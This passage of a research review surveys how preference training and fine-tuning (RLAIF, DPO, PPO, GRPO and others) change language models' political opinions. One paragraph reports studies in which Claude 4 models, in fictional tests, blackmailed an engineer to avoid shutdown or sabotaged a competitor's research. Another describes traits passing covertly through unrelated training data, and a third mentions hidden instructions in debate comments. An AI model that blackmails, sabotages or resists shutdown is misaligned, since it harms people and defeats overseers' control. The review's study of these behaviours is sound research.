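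AI judges may not differ much in their opinions. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. When the prompt didn't name a source, the models largely agreed with each other. When it attributed a statement to a Chinese person, all four rated the statement lower on average, and the effect was strongest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. However, preference datasets don't usually name an author for each answer, so this national bias has few chances to affect training. A more common problem may be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own writing. If a judge's own answers usually take one side, self-preference could train the new model to take that side as well as copy the judge's style.

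An AI judge's high agreement with human raters doesn't rule out a political leaning. If 2% of the pairs are political, reversing the raters' choice on every one of them would lower the judge's overall agreement by at most 2 points. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the highest agreement was 78% for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. The summary figure is slightly above the 73–77% rate at which raters agree with one another, but the researchers tested the judge only on summaries where the raters had been highly confident, which makes its task easier.

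Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's biases can pass into the labels and that reinforcement learning can then amplify them. They recommend trained human experts as the gold standard in high-stakes areas such as medicine, law and employment.

### How developers use AI feedback now

RLAIF was an experiment in 2022 and is now routine. Lambert explains in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that AI-written training data only worked well once models reached the level of GPT-4. Cost was a major reason for the change. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones.

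Manning describes a common arrangement in which AI judges do most of the labelling and people handle the difficult or sensitive cases. A developer who considers immigration sensitive could therefore have people judge pairs of answers about it. AI judges also score answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. A rubric for a question about immigration might require the answer to give the main arguments on both sides. Rubrics make the desired stance explicit and easy to inspect, though a judge still decides whether an answer meets the criteria.

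Liu and colleagues point to recent work on correcting AI labels, which combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data. They treat the AI judge as a stand-in for human preferences, so the key questions are how closely the two match and how the judge's errors affect the trained model. On contested political questions, somebody also has to choose which humans the judge should match.

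### Learning from the judge's answers

An AI judge can also write answers for the model to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that imitating these answers often works as well as training on the judge's preferences. They noticed that many open recipes used answers from GPT-3.5 for SFT and then preferences from the stronger GPT-4, so an improvement in the second stage could come from the stronger model rather than from learning by comparison.

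To test this, they used the same prompts to train several base models in different ways. In the RLAIF version, they used SFT to train each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between the fine-tuned model's answer and GPT-3.5's, and they used DPO to train the model on these choices. GPT-4 also judged the finished models, which should have given RLAIF an advantage.

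For most base models, adding RLAIF after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers, without RLAIF, did as well or better. When RLAIF followed SFT on GPT-4's answers, it added little. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a weak model's answers limit how much it can learn from a judge's feedback. If none of the answers is very good, the judge can only reward the least bad one, whereas SFT trains the model on a good answer. They don't extend this conclusion to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one.

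The same limit could apply to opinions. A judge that favors neutral answers on immigration can't reward them if the policy never writes any, but a single set of neutral example answers can teach the policy to write them. The experiment also makes it harder to attribute a change of opinion to RLAIF. When a model is trained first on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences, a shift after the second stage could reflect political differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues measured only how well the models followed instructions, so their results don't show whether this happens.

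#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Text from another model can carry traits that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The original model named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time, while the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time.

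The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, so the numbers don't contain information about owls that any model could learn. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that when two models start with the same parameters, a small training step that makes one imitate the other's output on any topic also moves its parameters towards the other's. This can change unrelated behavior too.

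The experiment used SFT, not RLAIF. In standard RLAIF, the policy writes the answers and the judge only chooses between them, which leaves much less room for hidden traits. The risk is more serious where a judge rewrites answers, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, or where a related model supplies the answers in a preference dataset. In those cases, the data could carry a political leaning even after every political prompt was removed. But a preference for owls is a simple trait, and the experiment doesn't show that opinions on immigration would transfer as easily.

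### Letting the public choose the principles

If an AI judge applies written principles, people outside the company can help write them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's suggestions. The researchers wrote a constitution from the rules that had broad support across different groups of voters.

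About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and impartiality more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution using Constitutional AI.

The two models performed about equally on language and math tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on BBQ, a test for stereotypes about nine social characteristics such as age and race. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively, while the other model tended to refuse. Their answers to the opinion polls in OpinionQA reflected similar political views.

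This is one of the few experiments that change the principles and then measure political opinions. It suggests that a constitution can affect how a model handles a sensitive topic without changing which side it favors. This may be because neither constitution took a position on most of the poll questions, so both models kept the leanings of the model they started from. A constitution with explicit political positions might have had a larger effect.

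### Training models on written values

Anthropic also uses RLAIF to shape Claude's character, with a list of character traits in place of a constitution. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the procedure. Claude writes prompts related to a desired trait, produces several answers and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic then trains a preference model on these rankings.

Some of the traits are political. In its 2025 account of how it measures political bias, Anthropic said it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit traits such as discussing politics fairly and avoiding strong partisan positions on disputed issues. Another trait is to answer so that a reader could not identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Claude models score highly on Anthropic's even-handedness test, but the scores don't show how much character training contributed, because there is no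 matching model trained without it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, so publishing or revising it does not itself train a model. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explained an earlier version, which encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits not to use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives, to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

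OpenAI's October 2026 revision, presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another of the five, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. On immigration, this would favor an answer that helps users form a view over one that tells them what to think. OpenAI's current models don't yet fully follow the new version, and the company is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). In RLAIF, a developer can give a document like this to the judge. OpenAI did so with its safety policies in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), where a judge that could read the policies rewarded answers during reinforcement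 learning.

#### Teaching the reasons

Some newer methods teach values mainly through text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown or sabotaged a competitor's research. They first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

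In a smaller dataset, users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, and the model gave careful answers in line with Claude's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and it led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behavior.

The most important step in making the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Misbehavior was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. This closely resembles the critique and revision stage of Constitutional AI, which is also SFT on AI-edited text rather than RLAIF.

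Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. A side result showed a weakness of preference training: selecting training examples with the preference model from Claude's RLHF worked worse than selecting them with a prompted AI judge. They think the preference model judged good behavior poorly in these unusual situations.

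Documents of this kind can change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. If preference training works the same way, two developers who first trained their models on different documents could use the same judge and pairs and still produce models with different opinions.

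Google DeepMind tried a similar approach with Gemini 3 Flash and compared SFT with a form of DPO. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the good ones more likely, so the team switched to a version that limits this. The results were sometimes slightly better than with SFT, but not consistently, and the team concluded that the extra difficulty wasn't worth it. They also found that a model can pick up unintended habits from examples that each look reasonable. After training on too many clarifying questions, an early version asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A dataset meant to teach political balance could similarly produce a model that gives both sides of questions with a clear answer.

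None of these experiments measured political opinions, and success in one setting may not carry over to another. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found, on a smaller scale, that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. A model that is neutral when a user asks about immigration could therefore still favor one side when choosing news stories for an app or summarizing a parliamentary debate.

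## Experiments that vary the algorithm and hold the data fixed

To isolate an algorithm's effect on a model's opinions, researchers have to train copies of one model on the same preference pairs with different algorithms. Few have done this and then measured opinions. Bhatia and colleagues came closest, using their 550 questions on 11 topics to compare PPO, DPO and SimPO on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with PPO on a different kind of value, the balance between informing people and pleasing them. Newer experiments add GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers now use.

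### SFT sets the starting point

Bhatia and colleagues first fine-tuned four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and the researchers used about 256,000 English examples from it. Alpaca contains about 52,000 tasks with answers, nearly all written by an older OpenAI model, and the researchers used about 47,000 of them.

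The two datasets produced different opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 points. Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point, but raised the share of supportive answers by 15. The WildChat change had a drift time of 0.09, so it was almost complete after a tenth of the training.

In both cases the model moved towards the stances in its data. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the "neutrality" that the models learned therefore came from GPT-3.5's refusals. Some of the measured change may also come from base models learning to answer questions at all.

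### What ordinary preference pairs do

Next, the researchers trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using 60,908 pairs from each. These are the changes on UltraFeedback for the smallest Llama model after WildChat, in percentage points of support, neutral and oppose:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
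| Climate action | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these drifts minimal and conclude that preference training mostly preserves the values set by SFT. This fits PPO on abortion, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, more than the 15-point rise on immigration that they cite as evidence of SFT's strong influence. They also write that DPO changed the stances slightly more than the other two methods. This is true for abortion, but SimPO changed them most on the other two topics.

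All three algorithms made neutral answers rarer. PPO and SimPO replaced them with support, whereas DPO replaced them mostly with opposition on immigration and climate. If these differences are real, training the same model on the same preference pairs shifted its answers in different directions depending on the algorithm.

Some of these changes may not be real. Each share comes from 250 answers to 50 questions, and answers to the same question tend to agree, so the margin of error for a share near 50% could be as large as 14 points. Using the same questions before and after training makes the comparison more precise, but a change of 5 or 10 points is still weak evidence. The choice of classifier seems to matter less, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

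#### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues explain the small drifts by a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar stances. They measure the gap in a pair as the distance between the two stance distributions:

gap = √( Σ (p(s | chosen) − p(s | rejected))² ), summed over support, neutral and oppose

If the classifier gives one answer a 90% chance of supporting immigration and a 10% chance of being neutral, and the other answer 80% and 20%, the gap between them is 0.14. The maximum gap is 1.41, when one answer has a 100% chance of supporting immigration and the other has a 100% chance of opposing it. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had very small gaps, and often differed only in style or tone.

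A large gap alone doesn't predict a drift, because the measure doesn't capture direction. If half the chosen answers in a dataset support immigration and half oppose it, every pair could have the maximum gap and the dataset would still favor neither side. Small gaps could add up over thousands of pairs if they all point the same way.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used a measure that does include direction. They compared the internal activations of the open model Olmo 3 on the chosen and rejected answers, and checked how far the difference pointed towards each of many values. Before any training, this measure predicted how DPO would change those values, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

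Their results are also a counterexample to the idea that preference training rarely moves values. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. According to *where do llm values come from*, an online account of the work, these two stages caused the largest changes, and the final reinforcement learning stage caused smaller ones. Each stage used different data, so the results don't show which algorithm is stronger, but they do show that DPO on a developer's real dataset can partly undo what SFT taught.

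### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had a Qwen 2.5 model write two answers to each, one supporting the position in question and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer is always the chosen one, and in the other version the labels are reversed. For the smallest Llama model after WildChat, the results on immigration were:

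| Chosen answers | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support immigration | support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | neutral | +1 | −51 | −12 |
| | oppose | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Oppose immigration | support | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| | neutral | −6 | −40 | +5 |
| | oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |

DPO can clearly change a model's opinions when the two responses in each pair express different ones. The evidence that this value gap matters is weaker for SimPO and PPO. SimPO raised support for immigration by 18 points on ordinary UltraFeedback and by only 15 on pairs designed to raise it. PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points on UltraFeedback and by 5 on the designed pairs. One likely reason is that UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so the models trained on it got more training.

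Immigration is only one topic, and the picture changes when all 11 are included. This table gives the average rise in the chosen stance, in points, calculated from the published results for each topic:

| Starting model | Chosen answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| | oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
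| | oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| After Alpaca | support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| | oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

The paper's Alpaca rows list identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen on every topic, but different drift times. At least one set of magnitudes is probably a copying error, though the figures may be right for one of the two models.

#### Does DPO only partly reverse a stance?

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already takes fairly often but only partly shifts a model towards a stance it rarely takes. Their example is immigration, where opposition rose but did not become dominant. (Their text gives the 46-point rise as a change in support, but the detailed results list it under opposition.)

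The model's starting point explains much of this. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a stance raises its probability from 60% to 92%, or from 10% to 45%. The second rise is slightly larger in percentage points but leaves the stance in the minority. An algorithm that shifts log-odds equally in both directions will therefore seem to amplify common opinions and only partly reverse rare ones.

The immigration results fit this account. If support started at 30% and opposition at 5%, for example, DPO would have raised the log-odds of support by about 2.4 and of opposition by about 3.0, a larger increase for the rarer stance.

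The results on the other topics don't support a general rule either. On abortion, DPO raised the Llama model's opposition by 90 points, so it must have gone from at most about 10% to at least 90%. The model moved further towards opposition than towards support in 6 of the 11 topics. Qwen's results fit the researchers' description better, with average rises of 44 points for support and 23 for opposition.

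DPO can also fall short by moving a model mostly toward neutral answers instead of the position the training pairs favor. When Qwen trained on pairs that favored opposing climate action, support fell by 37 points, but opposition rose by only 8 and neutral answers rose by 28, although no pair was designed to contain a neutral answer. Likelihood displacement could produce this pattern, because lowering the probability of the rejected answers can raise the probability of answers outside the pair.

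#### The claim about β

Bhatia and colleagues found that with PPO, a larger β kept the model's stances closer to where SFT left them, as the standard theory predicts. With DPO, they report that a smaller β led to less drift, which is the opposite of what the standard formula implies.

The paper's evidence comes from a test that varied β for one Llama model and tracked its share of supportive answers on three topics. This share is a poor measure of distance from the reference model, because a model can change a great deal without becoming more supportive. Measuring the KL divergence from the reference model at each value of β would settle the question. Until someone does, developers shouldn't lower β in the hope of protecting a model's existing opinions.

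#### Why PPO barely moved

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty. But they set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.05, at which each point of reward difference adds 20 to the log-odds in the optimal policy. Even a difference of 0.1 would raise the probability of a stance from 30% to 76%. Either training stopped far short of the optimum, or the reward model gave similar rewards to the answers that the policy wrote.

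The Alpaca results suggest that PPO itself doesn't prevent large shifts in a model's stance. Starting from an Alpaca-trained model, PPO raised opposition by up to 54 points and moved the model further than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. The main reported change was the SFT data.

A plausible explanation is that PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. After training on WildChat, the policy mostly gave neutral answers and refusals. The reward model had trained on pairs of supporting and opposing answers, so it had no examples of how to score a refusal. An Alpaca-trained model takes sides more often, which gives the reward model stances to reward or penalize. A researcher could check this by scoring each policy's answers before reinforcement learning begins.

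The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another possible cause. It was 20 times higher for DPO (0.00001) than for PPO and SimPO (0.0000005). DPO and SimPO both train directly on the stored pairs, so the learning rate alone could explain why SimPO had a smaller effect than DPO. The researchers suspected SimPO's margin γ instead, but changing γ made little difference.

### Informing people or pleasing them

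Murthy and colleagues used the same learning rate for DPO and PPO, and found much smaller differences between the two methods. Their test presents socially awkward situations, such as a friend asking what you thought of a cake, and doesn't measure political opinions. The prompt states how many stars out of five the speaker would give the cake, and the model chooses among eight replies, made up of four descriptions and their negations. For a one-star cake, "not amazing" is kinder than a blunt reply but less informative.

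The researchers then fitted a model from cognitive science, which Yoon and colleagues had developed to explain polite speech in people. It gives each reply u a total utility:

U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)

The three terms measure how well the reply conveys the true rating, how good the listener will feel, and how well the reply presents the speaker as honest or kind. The weights ω show how much the speaker cares about each term. The probability of a reply is proportional to exp(αU), so a speaker with a larger α chooses the best reply more reliably. φ describes the image the speaker wants to project, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative.

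In an invented example, a blunt reply has an informational utility of −0.2 and a social utility of 1.2, while "not amazing" has utilities of −1.0 and 2.2. If we ignore the third term and set α to 4, a speaker who puts 80% of the weight on information picks the blunt reply 85% of the time, and one who weighs the two equally picks it 40% of the time. The researchers did the reverse and inferred how a language model weighs these utilities from the replies it chose.

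They trained every combination of two models (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1), two datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO), eight runs in all. Each run began with SFT on the dataset's chosen answers. The results were:

- **Model:** Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on presentation, with both datasets and both algorithms. It also generally put slightly less weight on the listener's feelings.
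- **Dataset:** UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on feelings. The difference in feelings was clearer with DPO.
- **Algorithm:** DPO and PPO mostly produced similar patterns. The exception was φ, which PPO brought to about 0.7 in all four of its runs. With DPO, φ rose almost to 1 for Qwen on both datasets, while Llama stayed more balanced.

Most of the change happened in the first quarter of preference training. The datasets shifted the models' weights, but Qwen and Llama didn't converge even when they trained on the same data. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining may matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. This conclusion agrees with the evidence that reward models inherit values from their starting models. But the developers had already instruction-tuned both models, so the difference could come from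 that stage instead of pretraining.

The design also made it hard for the algorithms to differ. Training lasted one pass through the data, and all four PPO runs used the same existing reward model, ArmoRM, which had been trained on parts of both datasets. The researchers acknowledge both points. With PPO, the choice of dataset therefore affected only the SFT stage and the prompts. The shared reward model could also explain why PPO brought φ to the same level every time.

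#### Why neither study compares RLHF with RLAIF

Both studies used one dataset labelled by people, HH-RLHF, and one labelled by GPT-4, UltraFeedback. The datasets also differ in their prompts, their answers and the instructions to the judges, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of using human or AI judges.

If UltraFeedback makes a model more informative, any of these differences could be the cause, not just GPT-4's judgement. Bhatia and colleagues matched the datasets only in size. A further problem with Murthy and colleagues' study is that the reward model learned from both kinds of labels. A fair test would have both people and an AI label the same pairs, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and then measure the opinions of models trained on each set of labels.

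### Adding GRPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a variant of PPO. It samples several answers to a prompt from the policy and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The rewards can come from a reward model or from a simple check of the answer.

The most controlled comparison that includes GRPO is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026). They took opinion-poll questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each and trained models on the rewrites. In some versions of the training data every label was the Democratic answer, in others every label was the Republican answer, and nine versions mixed the two.

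Each algorithm used the same opinions differently. SFT trained the model to imitate the selected answer, DPO trained it to prefer that answer to the other group's, and GRPO rewarded it for choosing that answer. The researchers trained three base models in five ways, always starting with SFT. In most experiments, only the last stage used unbalanced data.

They then checked whether the model's preference for one group was stronger than the imbalance in the data. If 60% of the labels were Democratic and the model sided with Democrats on 75% of the questions where it matched either group, the amplification is 15 points. These are the averages over the three models and three ways of dividing the population (party, education and religion):

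| Training | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

On the questions covered in training, all five methods exaggerated the majority opinion on average, and those ending in GRPO exaggerated it least. The preference also spread to new questions, but more weakly. A negative number means that the model leaned in the same direction as its data, but less strongly.

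Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, because the main score counts only the model's most likely answer. A model that learned a 60/40 split perfectly, and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, would be scored as agreeing with Democrats 100% of the time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification was lower for all five methods but still positive. It fell most for SFT, so the ranking of the methods depends on which score is used.

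GRPO's mild result is surprising because this experiment used no KL penalty, so the policy that earns the most reward would always give the majority's answer. The researchers suggest that GRPO learns little once all eight answers to a prompt choose the same option, because their rewards are then nearly equal. This would also explain why GRPO has an especially small effect after DPO, which makes a model more certain of its answers. GRPO may therefore amplify less here because it learns less, not because it represents the minority better.

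#### Replacing an opinion the model already has

Liu and colleagues also started from 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and tried to bring each one back to an even balance. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset achieved this for every version. DPO on balanced data left the models close to their starting positions, and strongly partisan models reached an even balance only when a clear majority of the labels opposed their leaning.

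The formulas predict this difference. SFT trains the model to match the proportions in the data, whatever its starting point. DPO shifts the reference model's log-odds by an amount that depends on the labels, and evenly split labels produce no shift. If the reference model gives the Democratic answer 95% of the time and β = 0.1, the DPO optimum reaches even odds when about 57% of the labels favor the Republican answer. A run that stops before reaching the optimum would need a higher percentage.

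Combining DPO and GRPO made opinions harder to remove. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo 2 versions never reached an even balance with any mixture of labels. When DPO came last, this was true of 3 Llama versions, 7 Qwen versions and no OLMo 2 versions. So often the sequence that amplified new opinions least also preserved old opinions most.

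The models in these tests answered immediately. When the researchers trained them to write out their reasoning first, amplification largely disappeared, and the models' agreement with each group roughly followed its share of the labels. This matters for current chatbots, which often reason before answering. However, the SFT and DPO training used reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote to justify answers chosen in advance, so ordinary reasoning data might have a different effect.

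#### Copying one person's opinions

Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, tested how well different algorithms can teach a model one person's or party's politics. They trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents, then tested it on questions left out of training. The score (macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal importance) is 100 for perfect predictions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

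| Training | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| ORPO | 44 | 43 | 35 |
| SFT | 63 | 49 | 43 |
| GRPO | 55 | 37 | 35 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 67 | 53 | 41 |

SFT followed by GRPO was best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and GRPO alone did worse than SFT alone in eight. ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one stage, always did worse than SFT. With two other models it scored only about 24 on the Swiss questions, well below random guessing, so its training probably failed. Those scores are poor evidence of how ORPO affects opinions when it works.

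## Deliberate changes of political position

Several research groups have trained language models to take a political side, to answer on behalf of a named party, or to treat left and right alike. Their results show that a fairly small amount of data can greatly change a model's stated positions. The results are weaker evidence about which training method does this best, because the studies differ in models, data and tests, and most used only one method.

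### Pairs that favor the left or the right

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used DPO to move two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to the left or right. They collected posts from Truth Social, which has a mostly conservative audience, and from left-leaning forums on Reddit. The larger Llama 3 70B filtered out posts that were irrelevant or didn't fit the intended ideology. For each remaining post, it then wrote a prompt, an answer that fitted the ideology and an answer that opposed it. The final datasets had 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones.

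Some of the prompts aren't openly partisan. One is about how to make sure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. In the right-leaning dataset, the chosen answer relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, while the rejected one relies on the New York Times and the BBC.

During training, the researchers gave the models the Political Compass Test and five open prompts, such as what the model thinks of Donald Trump. GPT-4 scored the open answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The models moved in the intended direction on both tests. But five prompts are very few, the published list repeats one of them, and all of them ask directly about politicians, a party or the model's own ideology.

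Agiza and colleagues also used SFT to train versions of the models on 9,000 right-leaning or 11,000 left-leaning examples, and these versions moved in the intended direction too. The DPO versions wrote more coherent answers, but this could be because they learned from Llama's polished prose, while the SFT versions learned from rough social media posts.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, built two preference datasets from election manifestos in seven English-speaking countries. Political scientists had already labelled each sentence by topic and position. Each prompt presents one sentence and asks whether the model agrees. The chosen response is the left-wing one in the left-leaning dataset and the right-wing one in the right-leaning dataset. Each dataset has 20,000 pairs, made from 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements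 with the answer options in both orders. Agreement is the chosen response in exactly half the pairs, so a model can't succeed just by learning to agree.

Weeber and colleagues used DPO to train Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on 239 statements from European voting advice applications. Both models moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues. They moved much further to the right than to the left, which the researchers attribute to the models' left-leaning starting point. Equal shifts in log-odds would produce such a difference. If a model takes the left-wing position 80% of the time, adding 2 to the log-odds raises this to 97%, while subtracting 2 lowers it to 35%. The larger shift to the right therefore doesn't show that the models learned right-wing views more easily.

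DPO moved the models less in a second version, where the researchers selected sentences for the pairs with a standard left-right index instead of matching them to the eight policy issues in the test. They suspect that too many of those sentences were about topics the test didn't cover.

### Answers on behalf of a party or a voter

A model can also learn several political positions and give whichever one the user asks for. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on about 100,000 comments that Swiss parliamentary candidates had written for a voting advice application. Each prompt named a party, a language and a political issue. The chosen answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected one was a comment on the same issue by a candidate from another party.

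Without this training, the answers barely depended on the party. When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT wrote nearly the same "yes" for all four parties it was asked to represent, including the right-wing SVP. The researchers trained one version of Llama with SFT and another with ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT. They then measured how closely the answers resembled the candidates' real comments, on a scale where 1 is the closest match:

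| Model | Similarity to real comments |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, no further training | 0.08 |
| ChatGPT | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 with SFT | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 with ORPO | 0.64 |

This measure rewards writing like a Swiss candidate as well as taking the right position. The human evaluation is better evidence about the positions, and the ORPO model's answers won about 60% of their comparisons in it. Agreement between the evaluator and the researchers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.33, but it rose to 0.69 when the researchers excluded cases in which one side had rated the answers as similar.

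Berdoz and colleagues found that ORPO models did worse than SFT, which seems to conflict with this result. But each of their models predicted one candidate's answers, whereas Stammbach and colleagues trained one model on many candidates and judged its written comments. Neither study supports a general ranking of the two methods.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tried to represent individual voters. In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 election, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals from the programs of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on half of the participants, using each person's age, education, political orientation and other characteristics. The models then predicted the other half's choices.

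Llama 2 was the most accurate, at 77%. The models mostly did better than predicting that everyone would prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side. For example, when left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals over one that wasn't in his program, that rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives', even after training on equal numbers of each.

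The model was trained on people's choices between pairs, but not with DPO, and the aim was to predict other people's politics rather than change the model's own. Gudiño-Rosero uses DPO only as one way to protect AI-written summaries of a public debate from participants who hide instructions to the AI in their comments. Similarly, the 2026 paper *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* used DPO to help a model resist requests for politically slanted summaries.

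### Imitation without preference pairs

Preference training isn't necessary to change a model's politics. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado made three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo using only SFT:

- LeftWingGPT learned from about 34,000 pieces of text, including articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker.
- RightWingGPT learned from about 32,000, including articles from National Review and The American Conservative.
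- DepolarizingGPT learned from about 14,000 longer pieces, including material from a think tank that tries to combine left-wing and right-wing perspectives.

All three datasets also contained answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for them. On 11 forced-choice political questionnaires, the first two models moved towards their intended sides and the third, DepolarizingGPT, ended up closer to the center. Rozado thinks DepolarizingGPT's score reflects moderate answers rather than strong answers on opposite sides that cancel out.

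### Reinforcement learning against political bias

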